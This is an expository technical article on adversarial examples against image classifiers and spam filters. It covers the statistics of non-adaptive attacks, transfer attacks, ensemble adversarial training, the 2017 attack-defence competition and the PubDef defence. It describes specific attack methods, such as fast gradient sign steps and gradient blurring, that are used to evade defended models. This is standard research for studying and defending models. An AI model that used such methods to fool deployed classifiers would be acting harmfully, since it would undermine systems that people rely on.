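# Non-adaptive adversaries in machine learning: attacks fixed before the data are seen

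## What it means for an attacker to commit in advance

An adversarial example is an input built deliberately to make a trained model err. Spammers pad their emails with harmless words to get them past a filter, and researchers have altered stop signs so that a vision system misreads them. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, counts every such attempt, whether or not the change is small and whether or not the model errs. If only successful attempts counted, a model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by construction. Formal treatments of the spam version go back at least to 2004. The deep learning community took notice after 2013, when Battista Biggio's group and then Christian Szegedy's used a model's gradients (the derivatives of its output with respect to its input) to find inputs that cause errors. Szegedy's group did this with changes to images too slight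 for a person to see.

Most proofs about learning systems assume that examples are independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning that each one is drawn from the same distribution, separately from the others. An attacker violates this assumption, but can break one half without breaking the other. Goodfellow pointed out in *A Research Agenda* (2019) that most attacks in the research literature break only the "identical" half. If an attacker slightly modifies one test image after another, the modified images are still independent draws, but from a new distribution. This is clearest for a non-adaptive adversary, who chooses a rule for altering inputs before seeing the data.

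### The perturbation function

$D$ is the distribution of clean examples, each a pair of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$. A perturbation function $A$ turns the input into an altered one, $A(x, y, u)$. It may use the label and a random number $u$, drawn afresh for every example. The label does not change. The shifted distribution $D_A$ is the distribution of the altered pair $(A(x, y, u), y)$ when $(x, y)$ is drawn from $D$.

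A non-adaptive adversary fixes its attack $A$ before seeing the data that $A$ will alter. Statisticians call such an adversary oblivious. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2025) call an adversary oblivious if it must commit before the sample exists, and adaptive if it can look at the sample first.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gives an early, concrete example of such a rule. The adversary is a spammer facing a naive Bayes filter, which adds up a score over an email's features and blocks the email if the score exceeds a threshold. For each spam email, the spammer finds the cheapest set of feature changes that would bring the score under the threshold. He makes those changes if they cost less than a delivered email is worth to him, and otherwise sends the email unchanged. He has no control over innocent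 emails, so $A(x) = x$ for them, and the rule therefore depends on the label. The calculation for each email depends only on that email and the filter, not on other emails in the batch.

That last property is what the proof needs. Take $n$ clean examples, iid from $D$, and attach to each its own random number $u_i$, independent of everything else. The triples $(x_i, y_i, u_i)$ are then iid too. Let $g$ be the map that turns a triple into an altered example, $g(x, y, u) = (A(x, y, u), y)$, and write $z_i$ for the $i$-th altered example. For any sets $B_1, \dots, B_n$ of possible outcomes,

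$$P(z_1 \in B_1, \dots, z_n \in B_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P\big((x_i, y_i, u_i) \in g^{-1}(B_i)\big) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} D_A(B_i).$$

The first equality holds because the triples are independent and $g$ does not depend on the sample. The second is the definition of $D_A$. The joint probability therefore factors into one term per example, each with distribution $D_A$, so the altered examples are iid from $D_A$. If the attacker chooses $A$ at random, independently of the sample, the same argument holds conditional on that choice.

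*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) sorts out the several ways theorists write $A$. The simplest is one deterministic map per label that moves no input further than some budget $\epsilon$. A more general version assigns to each input a probability distribution over altered inputs, which amounts to adding the random number $u$. A still more general version drops the rule and lets the adversary pick, for each label, any distribution reachable from the clean one without moving any probability mass further than $\epsilon$. Each of these adversaries can do at least as much damage as the one before. Pydi and Jog also require that $D$ assign a probability to the set $g^{-1}(B)$, a technical condition that applied work usually ignores and that the phrase "any point within $\epsilon$" does not always guarantee.

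### What independence is worth

Suppose a trained model errs on a fraction $\hat{p}$ of $n$ altered test examples, and let $p$ be its true error rate under $D_A$. The $n$ outcomes are independent zero-or-one variables with mean $p$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent bounded variables strays from its mean, then gives

$$P(|\hat{p} - p| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

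Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives $t = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 2n}$. With $n = 10{,}000$, $t$ is 0.0136, so the test estimates the error rate under attack to within about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. This sampling guarantee does not depend on the size of the perturbation, the number of pixels, or whether the data come from an attacker.

Now suppose the file of 10,000 altered images contains only 200 distinct images, with 50 copies of each. A deterministic model gives the same answer on every copy, so the error rate over the 10,000 rows equals the error rate over the 200 images. The correct $n$ is therefore 200, and the margin grows to 9.6 points. Using $n = 10{,}000$ would overstate the test's precision by a factor of seven.

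Exact copies are an extreme case. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a more realistic one, in which an attacker produces many different adversarial versions of one natural image. Fifty different versions of each of 200 images do not bring the guarantee back to 1.4 points, because the model's average error over the versions of one image is a single number between 0 and 1, and there are still only 200 such independent numbers. The true precision lies between the two margins, depending on how alike the versions are.

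### Reacting to the drawn sample

An adaptive adversary bases its changes on information that a non-adaptive adversary lacks. It may react to the drawn sample, the trained model or the defender's responses, and these kinds of adaptation have quite different effects on the iid result.

An attacker who studies the whole sample before acting can change the seventh example based on the twelfth, so a function from examples to examples no longer describes the attack. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) therefore defines an adaptive adversary as a function, possibly a random one, from samples to samples. In the proof, $g$ then changes with the sample, and the factoring fails. Statisticians have studied at length how much an attacker gains from corrupting a sample after seeing it instead of before.

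When the purpose is only to measure a fixed model's error rate, an attacker sometimes gains nothing by seeing the sample first. Suppose the attacker wants as many errors as possible and may move each test input by up to $\epsilon$, regardless of how far the others are moved. The total number of errors is a sum in which each term depends on one altered input, so the best attack maximizes each term separately, and knowing the other inputs does not help with that. The observed error rate therefore cannot exceed the one produced by the worst input-by-input attack, to which Hoeffding's inequality applies. Seeing the sample does help when the inputs share a limit (for example, at most a tenth of them may be altered), when the attacker can swap inputs freely, or when the aim is something other than the error count, such as spoiling the training of a model.

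### Reacting to the trained model

A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the target model, the model under attack. It preserves the iid property on fresh test data, although it looks like the opposite of committing in advance and readers of the literature often assume that it doesn't.

The usual white-box attack on a model $h$ searches the neighbourhood of an input for the point at which the model's loss is greatest:

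$$A_h(x, y) = \arg\max_{x' \,:\, d(x, x') \le \epsilon} \text{loss}(h(x'), y).$$

In practice the search is approximate and often starts from a random point, which is chosen using the random number $u$. If $h$ was trained on other data, then both $h$ and $A_h$ are fixed with respect to the test examples, so the attacker adapts to the model but not to the test sample. The attack gives iid altered data when applied one example at a time to iid test data, by the same proof as before. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer fits this description, since he knows the filter completely.

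Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018) stated the observation as a lemma in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*. For a given model, the expected loss under the worst perturbation of each clean example equals the ordinary expected loss under a new distribution, formed by moving every clean example to its worst neighbour. The common practice of reporting a defence's error on an attacked test set is therefore as statistically sound as it appears. However, the margin of 1.4 points covers only sampling error. A better search algorithm is a different perturbation function and produces a different shifted distribution, on which the error rate may be much higher. Goodfellow also notes that the same metric takes the worst case over perturbations but only an average over starting points, because those are drawn from $D$.

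When the same attack runs on the model's own training data, the altered examples are no longer independent, even though the clean ones were and the attacker handled them one at a time. The model depends on every training example, so $A_h(x_i, y_i)$ depends on $(x_j, y_j)$ for all $j$. Replacing one training image and retraining would slightly change the attack on every remaining image.

Gao and colleagues tried to measure this dependence. They attacked training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using a one-step gradient method, and computed a statistical dependence score between random groups of 500 images. The average score rose steadily with the size of the perturbation, reaching a modest 13% above the score for natural images. Part of that rise may reflect how the altered images differ from natural ones rather than any dependence among them, and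 test images attacked once each would have been a better control. The measurement is therefore weaker evidence than the argument from how the data arise.

In practice, the problem shows up in adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked versions of its training images, recomputed as the model changes. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports an experiment in which a network fully fitted the CIFAR-10 training set even under attack but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images, about 50 points lower. If the 50,000 attacked training images had been a fresh iid sample for that model, Hoeffding's inequality would have allowed a discrepancy of about 0.6 points. Some of the gap is ordinary overfitting, since a model tends to do better on images it has fitted than on new ones, even without an attack. But well-tuned networks of this kind rarely overfit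 much on clean photographs. The gap is also not inevitable. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same procedure gave around 90% accuracy under attack and a fairly small difference between training and test accuracy.

Longer training can increase error on attacked test data. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that this error falls during training and then rises again, ending 8.2 points above its best value on CIFAR-10 and 22.8 points above it on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that error on the attacked training data keeps falling while test error rises, and that this effect is much weaker when the attacker's budget is small. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes the gap between the two errors as a persistent challenge. None of these experiments isolates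 dependence as the cause, but they show that treating attacked training data as a sample from a fixed shifted distribution can be badly misleading.

An attack can depend on the training data even if the attacker has never seen the target model. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) computed attacks on surrogate models, which are the attacker's own substitutes for the target, trained on the same data. Such a transfer attack is a fixed function on fresh test images but not on the training images, because the surrogate depends on all of them.

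A related difficulty arises in choosing a model rather than testing one. Every candidate $h$ has its own attack $A_h$ and therefore its own shifted distribution, so there is no single distribution to which the standard theory of learning could apply. Tu and colleagues get round this by noting that all the shifted distributions lie close to the clean one. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into another. The distance from the clean distribution to any shifted one never exceeds the attacker's budget, so they bound the loss for the worst distribution within that budget. The drawback is that the bound also allows for distributions no attacker of the given kind would produce.

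### Reacting to the defender's responses

Some attackers lack the model's parameters but can send it inputs and observe its outputs. Tramèr and colleagues call them interactive black-box adversaries, and their attacks are called query attacks. Even if such an attack is labeled "adaptive", the altered test examples remain iid when the model never changes and the attacker starts from scratch on each example. In that case, the queries are a laborious way of computing a function of that example and the model.

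An attacker who learns from the first hundred inputs which changes work, and uses that knowledge on the next hundred, makes the later examples depend on the earlier ones. In the extreme case, the attacker finds one input that the model gets wrong and sends it repeatedly. The proof fails because of this dependence, not because of the number of queries.

The defender may also respond by changing the model. In the sequence Dalvi and colleagues describe, the classifier starts out as if no adversary existed, the adversary picks the best rule $A$ against it, the classifier's owner retrains for data altered by $A$, and the cycle repeats. Within a round, the perturbation function is fixed and test examples are iid from that round's $D_A$. Between rounds, the distribution changes as a function of the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues stress that, because of this dependence, methods designed for data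 that merely drift over time do not work.

### One random pattern for every input

The proof required a fresh random number for each example. Without one, the altered examples may not be independent. Suppose an attacker draws one pattern $v$ at random, without looking at any data, and adds it to every input. This attacker is non-adaptive in every sense. Given $v$, the altered examples are iid, because "add $v$" is a fixed perturbation function. If $v$ is unknown, they are only exchangeable. Reordering them does not change their joint distribution, but each one carries information about $v$ and therefore about all the others.

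Suppose half of all patterns leave a model at 2% error and the other half raise it to 60%. If the attacker draws a new pattern for each input, the altered examples are iid and the error rate is 31%, so a test on 10,000 of them will give a result close to that. If the attacker uses one pattern for all inputs, the test will give a result near 2% or near 60%. It measures the error for that pattern precisely, but provides only one sample for predicting the error under the attacker's next pattern.

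If the attacker looks at the test images before choosing the pattern, the altered examples are not iid even given the pattern, but the guarantee can weaken only slightly. Suppose the attacker has prepared 1,000 patterns and applies whichever causes the most errors on this test set. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the error estimate for each pattern separately, and all 1,000 estimates hold together if each is allowed a thousandth of the 5% risk. With 10,000 images, the margin grows from 1.4 points to 2.3, because it depends on the number of patterns only through its logarithm. If the attacker instead tunes a pattern freely on the test images, it is not chosen from a short list prepared in advance, and this calculation gives no useful bound. Tuning on separate images does not weaken the guarantee, however long it takes.

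### An example with two features

The discussion so far covers how well one can measure error under $D_A$, but not how useful a low error rate under $D_A$ is. A small example, with numbers chosen for convenience, shows the limits of its usefulness.

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has two features that are independent given the label. $x_1$ is normal with mean $y$ and standard deviation 1, and $x_2$ is normal with mean $0.5y$ and standard deviation 0.25. The second feature predicts the label better because its signal is half as strong but its noise is only a quarter as large.

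The best linear rule weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. The weights are $1/1 = 1$ for $x_1$ and $0.5/0.0625 = 8$ for $x_2$, so its prediction is the sign of $x_1 + 8x_2$. This score has mean $y + 4y = 5y$ and variance $1 + 64 \times 0.0625 = 5$, which puts its mean $\sqrt{5}$ standard deviations from zero. The rule errs when noise flips the score's sign, which happens 1.3% of the time.

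Now let a non-adaptive adversary use the perturbation function that shifts $x_2$ by $-y$. The mean of $x_2$ changes from $0.5y$ to $-0.5y$, the mean of the score becomes $y - 4y = -3y$, and the rule misclassifies 91% of inputs. But the altered examples are iid, so the defender can collect some and retrain. The best rule for the shifted data has weights 1 and $-8$, and its error is 1.3% again. Goodfellow's 2018 overview says that when the attacker moves first, the defender trains on the attacks and usually wins, and that the exercise is little more interesting than adding variety to a dataset.

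When the attacker stops, the data return to $D$. The retrained rule relies on $x_2$ pointing the wrong way, so it errs on 91% of ordinary inputs. A rule that ignores $x_2$ and predicts the sign of $x_1$ errs on 15.9% with or without the attack.

| Rule | Error on clean data | Error on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of $x_1 + 8x_2$ (best for clean data) | 1.3% | 91% |
| Sign of $x_1 - 8x_2$ (best for shifted data) | 91% | 1.3% |
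| Sign of $x_1$ | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The retrained rule's 1.3% was real, and a test on 10,000 shifted examples would have confirmed it to within 1.4 points. But robustness to a fixed perturbation describes how a rule performs on one distribution, and no amount of data from that distribution can show how the rule performs on another, including the clean one.

Tramèr and colleagues proved a bound with this structure for models trained on attacks from several fixed sources. With high probability, the gap between a model's average loss on $N$ training attacks and its expected loss on attacks from a new source is at most the sum of three terms. Two shrink to zero as $N$ grows. The third doesn't depend on $N$ and measures how much the agreement between two models can change when attacks from the new source replace the training attacks. That change is large in the two-feature example, since the rules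 $x_1 + 8x_2$ and $x_1$ agree on at least 82% of clean inputs but at most 25% of shifted ones.

If a defender cannot tell whether the data are clean or shifted, any rule they choose, linear or not, will err on at least 15.9% of inputs under one of the two distributions. This is because the average of a rule's two error rates equals its error rate on an equal mixture of clean and shifted data. In that mixture, $x_2$ is equally likely to centre on $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ whatever the label, so it carries no information about the label, and the best possible rule is the sign of $x_1$, with 15.9% error. This rule has the same error rate under both distributions and is unaffected by anything an attacker does to $x_2$, but it gives up 14.6 percentage points of accuracy when there is no attack.

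## Attacks transferred between image classifiers

An image altered to fool one classifier often fools another that does the same job, so an attacker can develop attacks on a surrogate model without using the target. A defender who wants to train on altered images can use these transfer attacks as a fixed perturbation function, unlike the worst attack on the model in training, which changes whenever the model does. In 2017 Tramèr and colleagues used transfer for defence by training image classifiers on attacks against other models, whose parameters stayed fixed throughout.

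Attackers can be divided into three types by what they know about the target. The white-box adversary knows everything, including the random numbers used in training. The non-interactive black-box adversary knows the architecture and the training procedure, including any defence built into it, and can draw its own examples from the data distribution $D$. It does not know the target's parameters, so it trains a local model and attacks that. The interactive black-box adversary can also attack by querying the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) keeps this division. Its attacker has full access to the surrogate models but cannot query the target while computing the attack.

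A "non-interactive" adversary can still be adaptive in principle. The formal definition gives it a whole set of test images and lets it return a set of altered ones, so it could alter one image based on another. The attacks in the experiments treat each image separately, so altered versions of fresh test images are iid.

### How training can weaken the attack

Finding the worst altered version of each training image takes many gradient computations, which made adversarial training very expensive on ImageNet in 2017. Researchers took a single step instead:

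$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(h(x), y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method takes a step that would maximize the loss $L$ within the budget $\epsilon$ if $L$ were linear around $x$. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier of the time, against a close variant that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

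A flexible network can reach a low loss on such images in two ways. It can correctly classify every image within the budget, which is what the defender wants. Or its loss surface can curve so sharply around each image that the gradient there poorly predicts how the loss will change, and the single step lands on an image that is easy to classify. Tramèr and colleagues call this second outcome a degenerate minimum. It is possible because the same parameters determine both the model and the attack on it.

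The loss of the adversarially trained Inception v3 curved sharply. A single-step attack on this network reached only 7% of the loss that a multi-step attack found, compared with about 19% on an ordinary Inception v3. Its gradients were larger on average (0.17, up from 0.10) but pointed in directions less useful to the attack. Attack images computed on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks. They raised the error of Inception v4 to 31.1%, while images from the ordinary Inception v3 raised it to 39.2%.

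The trained network misclassified 26.6% of images under a white-box single-step attack, but 40.8% under the strongest transferred attack. A white-box attacker can also use any transferred attack, so full knowledge of the network cannot put the attacker at a disadvantage. The white-box error was lower because the single-step method was weak. Taking a small random step away from the image before computing the gradient raised the white-box error to 64.8%.

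### Attacks from static models

Ensemble adversarial training prevents this by taking some of the training attacks from pre-trained models that never change. Single-step attacks replace half the images in each batch, and the model used to generate them is chosen at random from the one in training and two or three static ones. The model in training has no influence on the static models' attacks, so it can lower its loss on them only by classifying them correctly.

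To test the result, Tramèr and colleagues held three other networks out of training. They ran five attack algorithms on each of the three and on all three together, which gave 20 transfer attacks. They recorded each model's error on 10,000 test images under the worst of the 20.

| Inception v3 version | Clean error | White-box single-step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
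| Trained on its own attacks | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble-trained, two static models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Ensemble-trained, three static models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

The best ensemble-trained version cut the worst transferred error from 40.8% to 33.4%, but raised the error on clean images by 2.2 points. Adding a third static model changed the transferred error by only 0.6 points, which is less than the sampling error on 10,000 images. It also made the white-box error much worse, because fewer of the training attacks came from the model itself. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the benefit came mainly from separating the attack from the model in training, and only marginally from the variety of attacks.

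The method did not defend against white-box attackers, whose multi-step attacks and attacks with a random first step still succeeded about as often as before. Tramèr and colleagues judged that these attacks mattered to a black-box attacker only if they transferred reliably, which they did not in 2017. The strongest transferred attacks in the tests were single-step ones.

### The bound and the data it assumes

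The theoretical support for the method is the three-term bound described earlier, which comes from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn on some distributions and then face another. Let $\mathcal{A}_1, \dots, \mathcal{A}_k$ be the shifted distributions that $k$ static attacks produce, and let $\mathcal{A}^*$ be the one that a future attacker produces. The model trains on $N$ examples, $N/k$ from each known source. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every model $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

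$$\big|\hat{R}(h, \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}) - R(h, \mathcal{A}^*)\big| \le \text{disc}_{\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}, \mathcal{A}^*) + 2R_N(\mathcal{H}) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right).$$

On the left, $\hat{R}$ is the average loss on the training attacks and $R$ is the expected loss on the future attack. $R_N(\mathcal{H})$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models in the class can fit random labels.

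The discrepancy is the only term that more data cannot shrink. It is the average, over the known sources, of the largest change in any two models' rate of agreement when the future attack replaces that source. If two networks give the same answer on 95% of images from a known source but on only 60% of images from the future attack, the largest change for that source is at least 35 percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues interpret a small discrepancy to mean that models rank similarly in robustness to the known and future attacks.

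The discrepancy term is probably large for deep networks. If the new attack leaves traces in an image that the old ones didn't, a flexible class will contain two networks that agree on nearly all the old attacks and disagree on nearly all the new ones. The discrepancy is then close to 1, and the bound gives no useful guarantee. The bound is more useful for showing that future attacks must resemble past ones than for providing numerical guarantees, and Tramèr and colleagues turned to experiments for ImageNet.

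The theorem also treats the $N$ training attacks as independent draws from their sources, but in the experiments they were not, because the static models had been trained on the same ImageNet images that the attacks later altered. In the formal definition, the attacker draws its own data from $D$. Tramèr and colleagues note that their attackers instead used the target's training set, which they say makes these attackers slightly stronger. The error rates in the table are unaffected, because neither the targets nor the surrogates had trained on the test images. For the theorem to apply to the training attacks, a defender would have to train the static models on one part of the data and attack the rest.

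The proof also leaves out the attacks computed on the model being trained, although the method uses them. These attacks change as the model changes, so no one can fix their distribution beforehand. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless say that the proof is easy to extend to them.

### The 2017 competition

Researchers who choose the attacks used to test a defence may choose weak ones. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain ran for the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference to avoid this problem. Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs, and the organizers ran them against each other. The attack programs could not query the defences, and teams had to fix them before seeing the 5,000 new images used in the final round. In that round, an attack could change each pixel value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16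 steps on the 255-step scale, with the limit drawn at random for each batch of 100 images.

The organizers ranked 107 defences by their average accuracy over all attacks that ran without failing. Judging by the scores, there were 145 such attacks.

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network (winner) | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random changes to the image, then an ensemble-trained model | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
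| Ensemble-trained model alone (baseline) | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning team trained a network to remove perturbations from images, using attacks computed in advance on many models. The defence's accuracy averaged 95.3% over 145 submitted attacks, but one of them brought it down to 11.8%. That attack fooled the defence on 88% of images, yet it lowered the average by only 0.6 points. The 65 entries in the targeted track also raised the average, since they had to force one particular wrong label and were much weaker.

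Chance cannot explain the low figure of 11.8%. If each attack treats its images separately, Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of the 145 accuracies. With 5,000 images, it gives 95% confidence that all 145 are within 2.9 percentage points of their true values. The 95.3% applies to a defender who faces every entrant equally often, but 11.8% is the relevant figure when an attacker can pick from the entries.

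The baseline was an Inception ResNet v2, a larger network, that Tramèr and colleagues had trained by their method. In the first development round it ranked first of 70 entries with an average score of 95.3%, the same score that later won the final. They then published the model, which let entrants compute white-box attacks on it. By the final round its average score had dropped to 77.3%, and its worst-case score was 1.9%. The winning attack was computed against eight networks at once, three of them ensemble-trained.

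Publication does not account for the whole drop, because the images also differed between the two rounds and the attacks had improved in general. Entrants had received the first round's 1,000 test images at the start of the competition and could have tuned their attacks on them. The final images stayed secret, so the final attacks could not depend on them, and the 77.3% is the more reliable measurement. Entrants could still adapt those attacks to the published model. The 24th-placed team randomly changed each image before passing it to the published model, and no attack in the contest reduced this defense's accuracy below 53.6%.

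### A better attack on the same surrogates

Two years later, in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) attacked eight defences, including three ensemble-trained models and the competition's top three. They used only four undefended networks as surrogates.

They started from the observation that defended networks rely on different parts of an image than undefended ones. An attack fitted closely to an undefended network's gradient at one image therefore transfers badly. They looked instead for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image at once. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow. But these networks respond almost identically when an image moves by a few pixels, so the gradient at a shifted copy is roughly the original gradient, shifted. Averaging over the copies then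 amounts to blurring one gradient with a fixed kernel $W$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x L(h(x), y)\big).$$

The blur can be added to any gradient-based attack. The table shows how often attacks made against all four surrogates at once fooled the defences, with a budget of 16 pixel steps.

| Attack | Average over eight defences | Competition winner | Ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 |
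|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 21.4% | 4.9% | 13.4% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 45.6% | 38.6% | 32.8% |
| Ten steps with random resizing and padding | 61.9% | 57.7% | 45.9% |
| The same, with blurred gradients | 82.0% | 82.6% | 78.0% |

The ensemble-trained model had been trained on attacks made with the same architectures as two of the four surrogates, Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2. With Inception ResNet v2 as the only surrogate, a plain single-step attack fooled this model on 10.2% of images, and the best blurred attack fooled it on 59.5%. A perturbation function consists of a surrogate and an algorithm, and training had made the model resistant to one algorithm on that kind of surrogate. The discrepancy in the bound was large even though the surrogate's architecture had been used in training. The theorem still held, but its condition that future attacks resemble past ones was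 not met.

Dong and colleagues' attack is fixed for each new test image, but they chose the shape and size of its kernel by measuring success against the defences, which is a mild adaptation to the defender's responses. With 1,000 test images, choosing the best of all 33 combinations of shape and size they considered would widen the margin of error from 4.3 to 6.0 points, too little to matter beside a jump from 21% to 82%. An attacker with no access to the defences would have had to tune the kernel on his own defended models.

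Researchers still use the ensemble-trained Inception networks as targets. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) includes them in its tests and reports a 10.30% increase in success rate against adversarially trained models when the surrogates are transformers, a newer kind of network.

### A game over public models

Ensemble training uses a few known attacks in the hope that the model will also resist unknown ones. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) instead listed the attacks to defend against. Their attacker downloads a public model for the same task, runs a known algorithm on it and sends the result to the target. The attacker can't train a model, doesn't know the target's training set and can't run a query attack. They argue that ordinary security measures, such as secret parameters and limits on queries, can deal with most other attackers, while this attack is easy to run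 and hard to block.

The attacker then chooses from finitely many pairs $(S, A)$ of a public model and an algorithm. This makes the problem a zero-sum game in which the defender's payoff is accuracy. In a small version with four public models and one algorithm, the defender trains four models, one against each attack, and picks one at random. If both sides play optimally, average accuracy is 73.0%.

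A single model trained on an even mixture of the four attacks does much better, with accuracies of 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%. Mixing works here because the defenses against these attacks are compatible, so one network could learn to resist all four. In the two-feature example, no single rule could do well on both the clean and the shifted data, because they required opposite weights on $x_2$.

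The full defence, PubDef, trains on attacks made with one algorithm and three or four public models. Sitawarin and colleagues tested it against 264 attacks (24 public models times 11 algorithms). They reported its accuracy under the most effective attack, assuming that the attacker knows the defence and picks the best pair of model and algorithm.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean / attacked | CIFAR-100, clean / attacked | ImageNet, clean / attacked |
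|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Best white-box adversarial training | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

Defending only against transferred attacks, and not white-box ones, improves accuracy both under those attacks and on clean images. Training is also faster because the attacks do not depend on the model being trained, so the defender can compute them once beforehand. Fifty passes over the data take about half as long as ordinary adversarial training.

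The model was trained on only a few of the 264 attacks. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% under the worst of those and 88.6% under the worst of the rest. On ImageNet the drop was larger, from 70.6% to 63.0%, and the strongest attack was a combination that included Dong and colleagues' blurring.

This generalization depended on how the public models were trained. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted them into four groups: ordinary training, training for robustness to image corruption, and two kinds of adversarial training that measure the size of a perturbation differently. PubDef needed one model from each group. Leaving out the corruption-trained model lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 points, and leaving out one of the adversarially trained models lowered it by 28.5. Training on all 24 models instead of four added only about one point. So attacks from one group are similar enough that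 one model can represent the group, but attacks from a public model trained in a fifth way could be unlike any that PubDef was trained on.

PubDef's other limits follow from its assumptions. A white-box attack reduces its accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, a query attack with 1,000 queries per image reduces its accuracy to 8.8%, while the best adversarially trained model keeps 67.3%. Adding random noise to each input, an existing defence against query attacks, raises PubDef's accuracy under attack to 79.8% but lowers its clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate and possibly bypass the defence.

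Later studies examine the attacker's choice of surrogate. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that defences built to withstand AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, also help against black-box attacks. But a defence that combines several models can do less well when the surrogate resembles one of them. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that, on average, attacks work better when the surrogate and target are either both defended or both undefended. This match mattered most for the attacks that were strongest against defended models.

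In 2017, attacks from adversarially trained networks were weaker against almost every target, because the training had distorted the networks' gradients. The newer result gives even an attacker who makes no queries a reason to find out whether the target has a defence. It also suggests that transfer attacks can exceed the 82% success rate that Dong and colleagues achieved using only undefended surrogates.

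### When the attacker has the training set

PubDef's advantage over white-box adversarial training raises the question of how much harder it is to learn against a worst-case attacker. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, by Schmidt and colleagues, answered this in 2018 for a simple model of data. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input $x$ is $y\theta$ plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of its $d$ coordinates. The unknown vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. The noise is much larger, with $\sigma = c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$.

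Without an attacker, one training example is enough. Let $w = y_1 x_1$, which equals $\theta$ plus noise, and let the classifier label $x$ with the sign of $w \cdot x$. For a new example, $y(w \cdot x)$ has mean close to $d$ and standard deviation close to $\sigma^2\sqrt{d} = c^2 d$. The mean is therefore about $1/c^2$ standard deviations above zero in any dimension, and a suitable $c$ makes the error 1%.

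An attacker who knows $w$ and can move every input coordinate by up to $\epsilon$ can lower the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of $w$'s coordinates. Most of each coordinate of $w$ is noise of size about $\sigma$, so the reduction is of order $\epsilon\sigma d$, which for large $d$ far exceeds the mean score of $d$. Averaging $n$ training examples shrinks the noise in $w$ by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, and the classifier becomes safe once $n$ reaches a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm errs on about half of the attacked inputs. For fixed $\epsilon$, robust learning therefore needs about $\sqrt{d}$ examples where ordinary learning needs one.

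The proof does not need an attacker who adapts to the trained model. Its attacker uses the training sample to compute the best estimate $\bar{z}$ of $\theta$, then subtracts $\bar{z}$ from every positive test input and adds it to every negative one. Given the training sample, the altered positives and negatives have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. When the sample is small, the coordinates of $\bar{z}$ are also small, and the shift fits within the budget. The attacker chooses one fixed shift per class without seeing the classifier or the test data, and the altered test inputs are iid.

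The attacker does have the training sample, and his success in this model depends on it. Suppose he must choose his perturbation function without it, though he may know $\theta$ exactly and tailor the change $\Delta$ to each test input. The score of the one-example classifier then changes by $w \cdot \Delta$, which is $\theta \cdot \Delta$ plus a noise term. The first part is at most $\epsilon d$ in size. The second is only of order $\epsilon\sigma\sqrt{d}$, because the noise in $w$ is independent of $\Delta$, and this is negligible compared with $d$ when $d$ is large. With $\epsilon = 1/4$, the mean score falls by at most a quarter, and the error rises from 1% to about 4% at worst.

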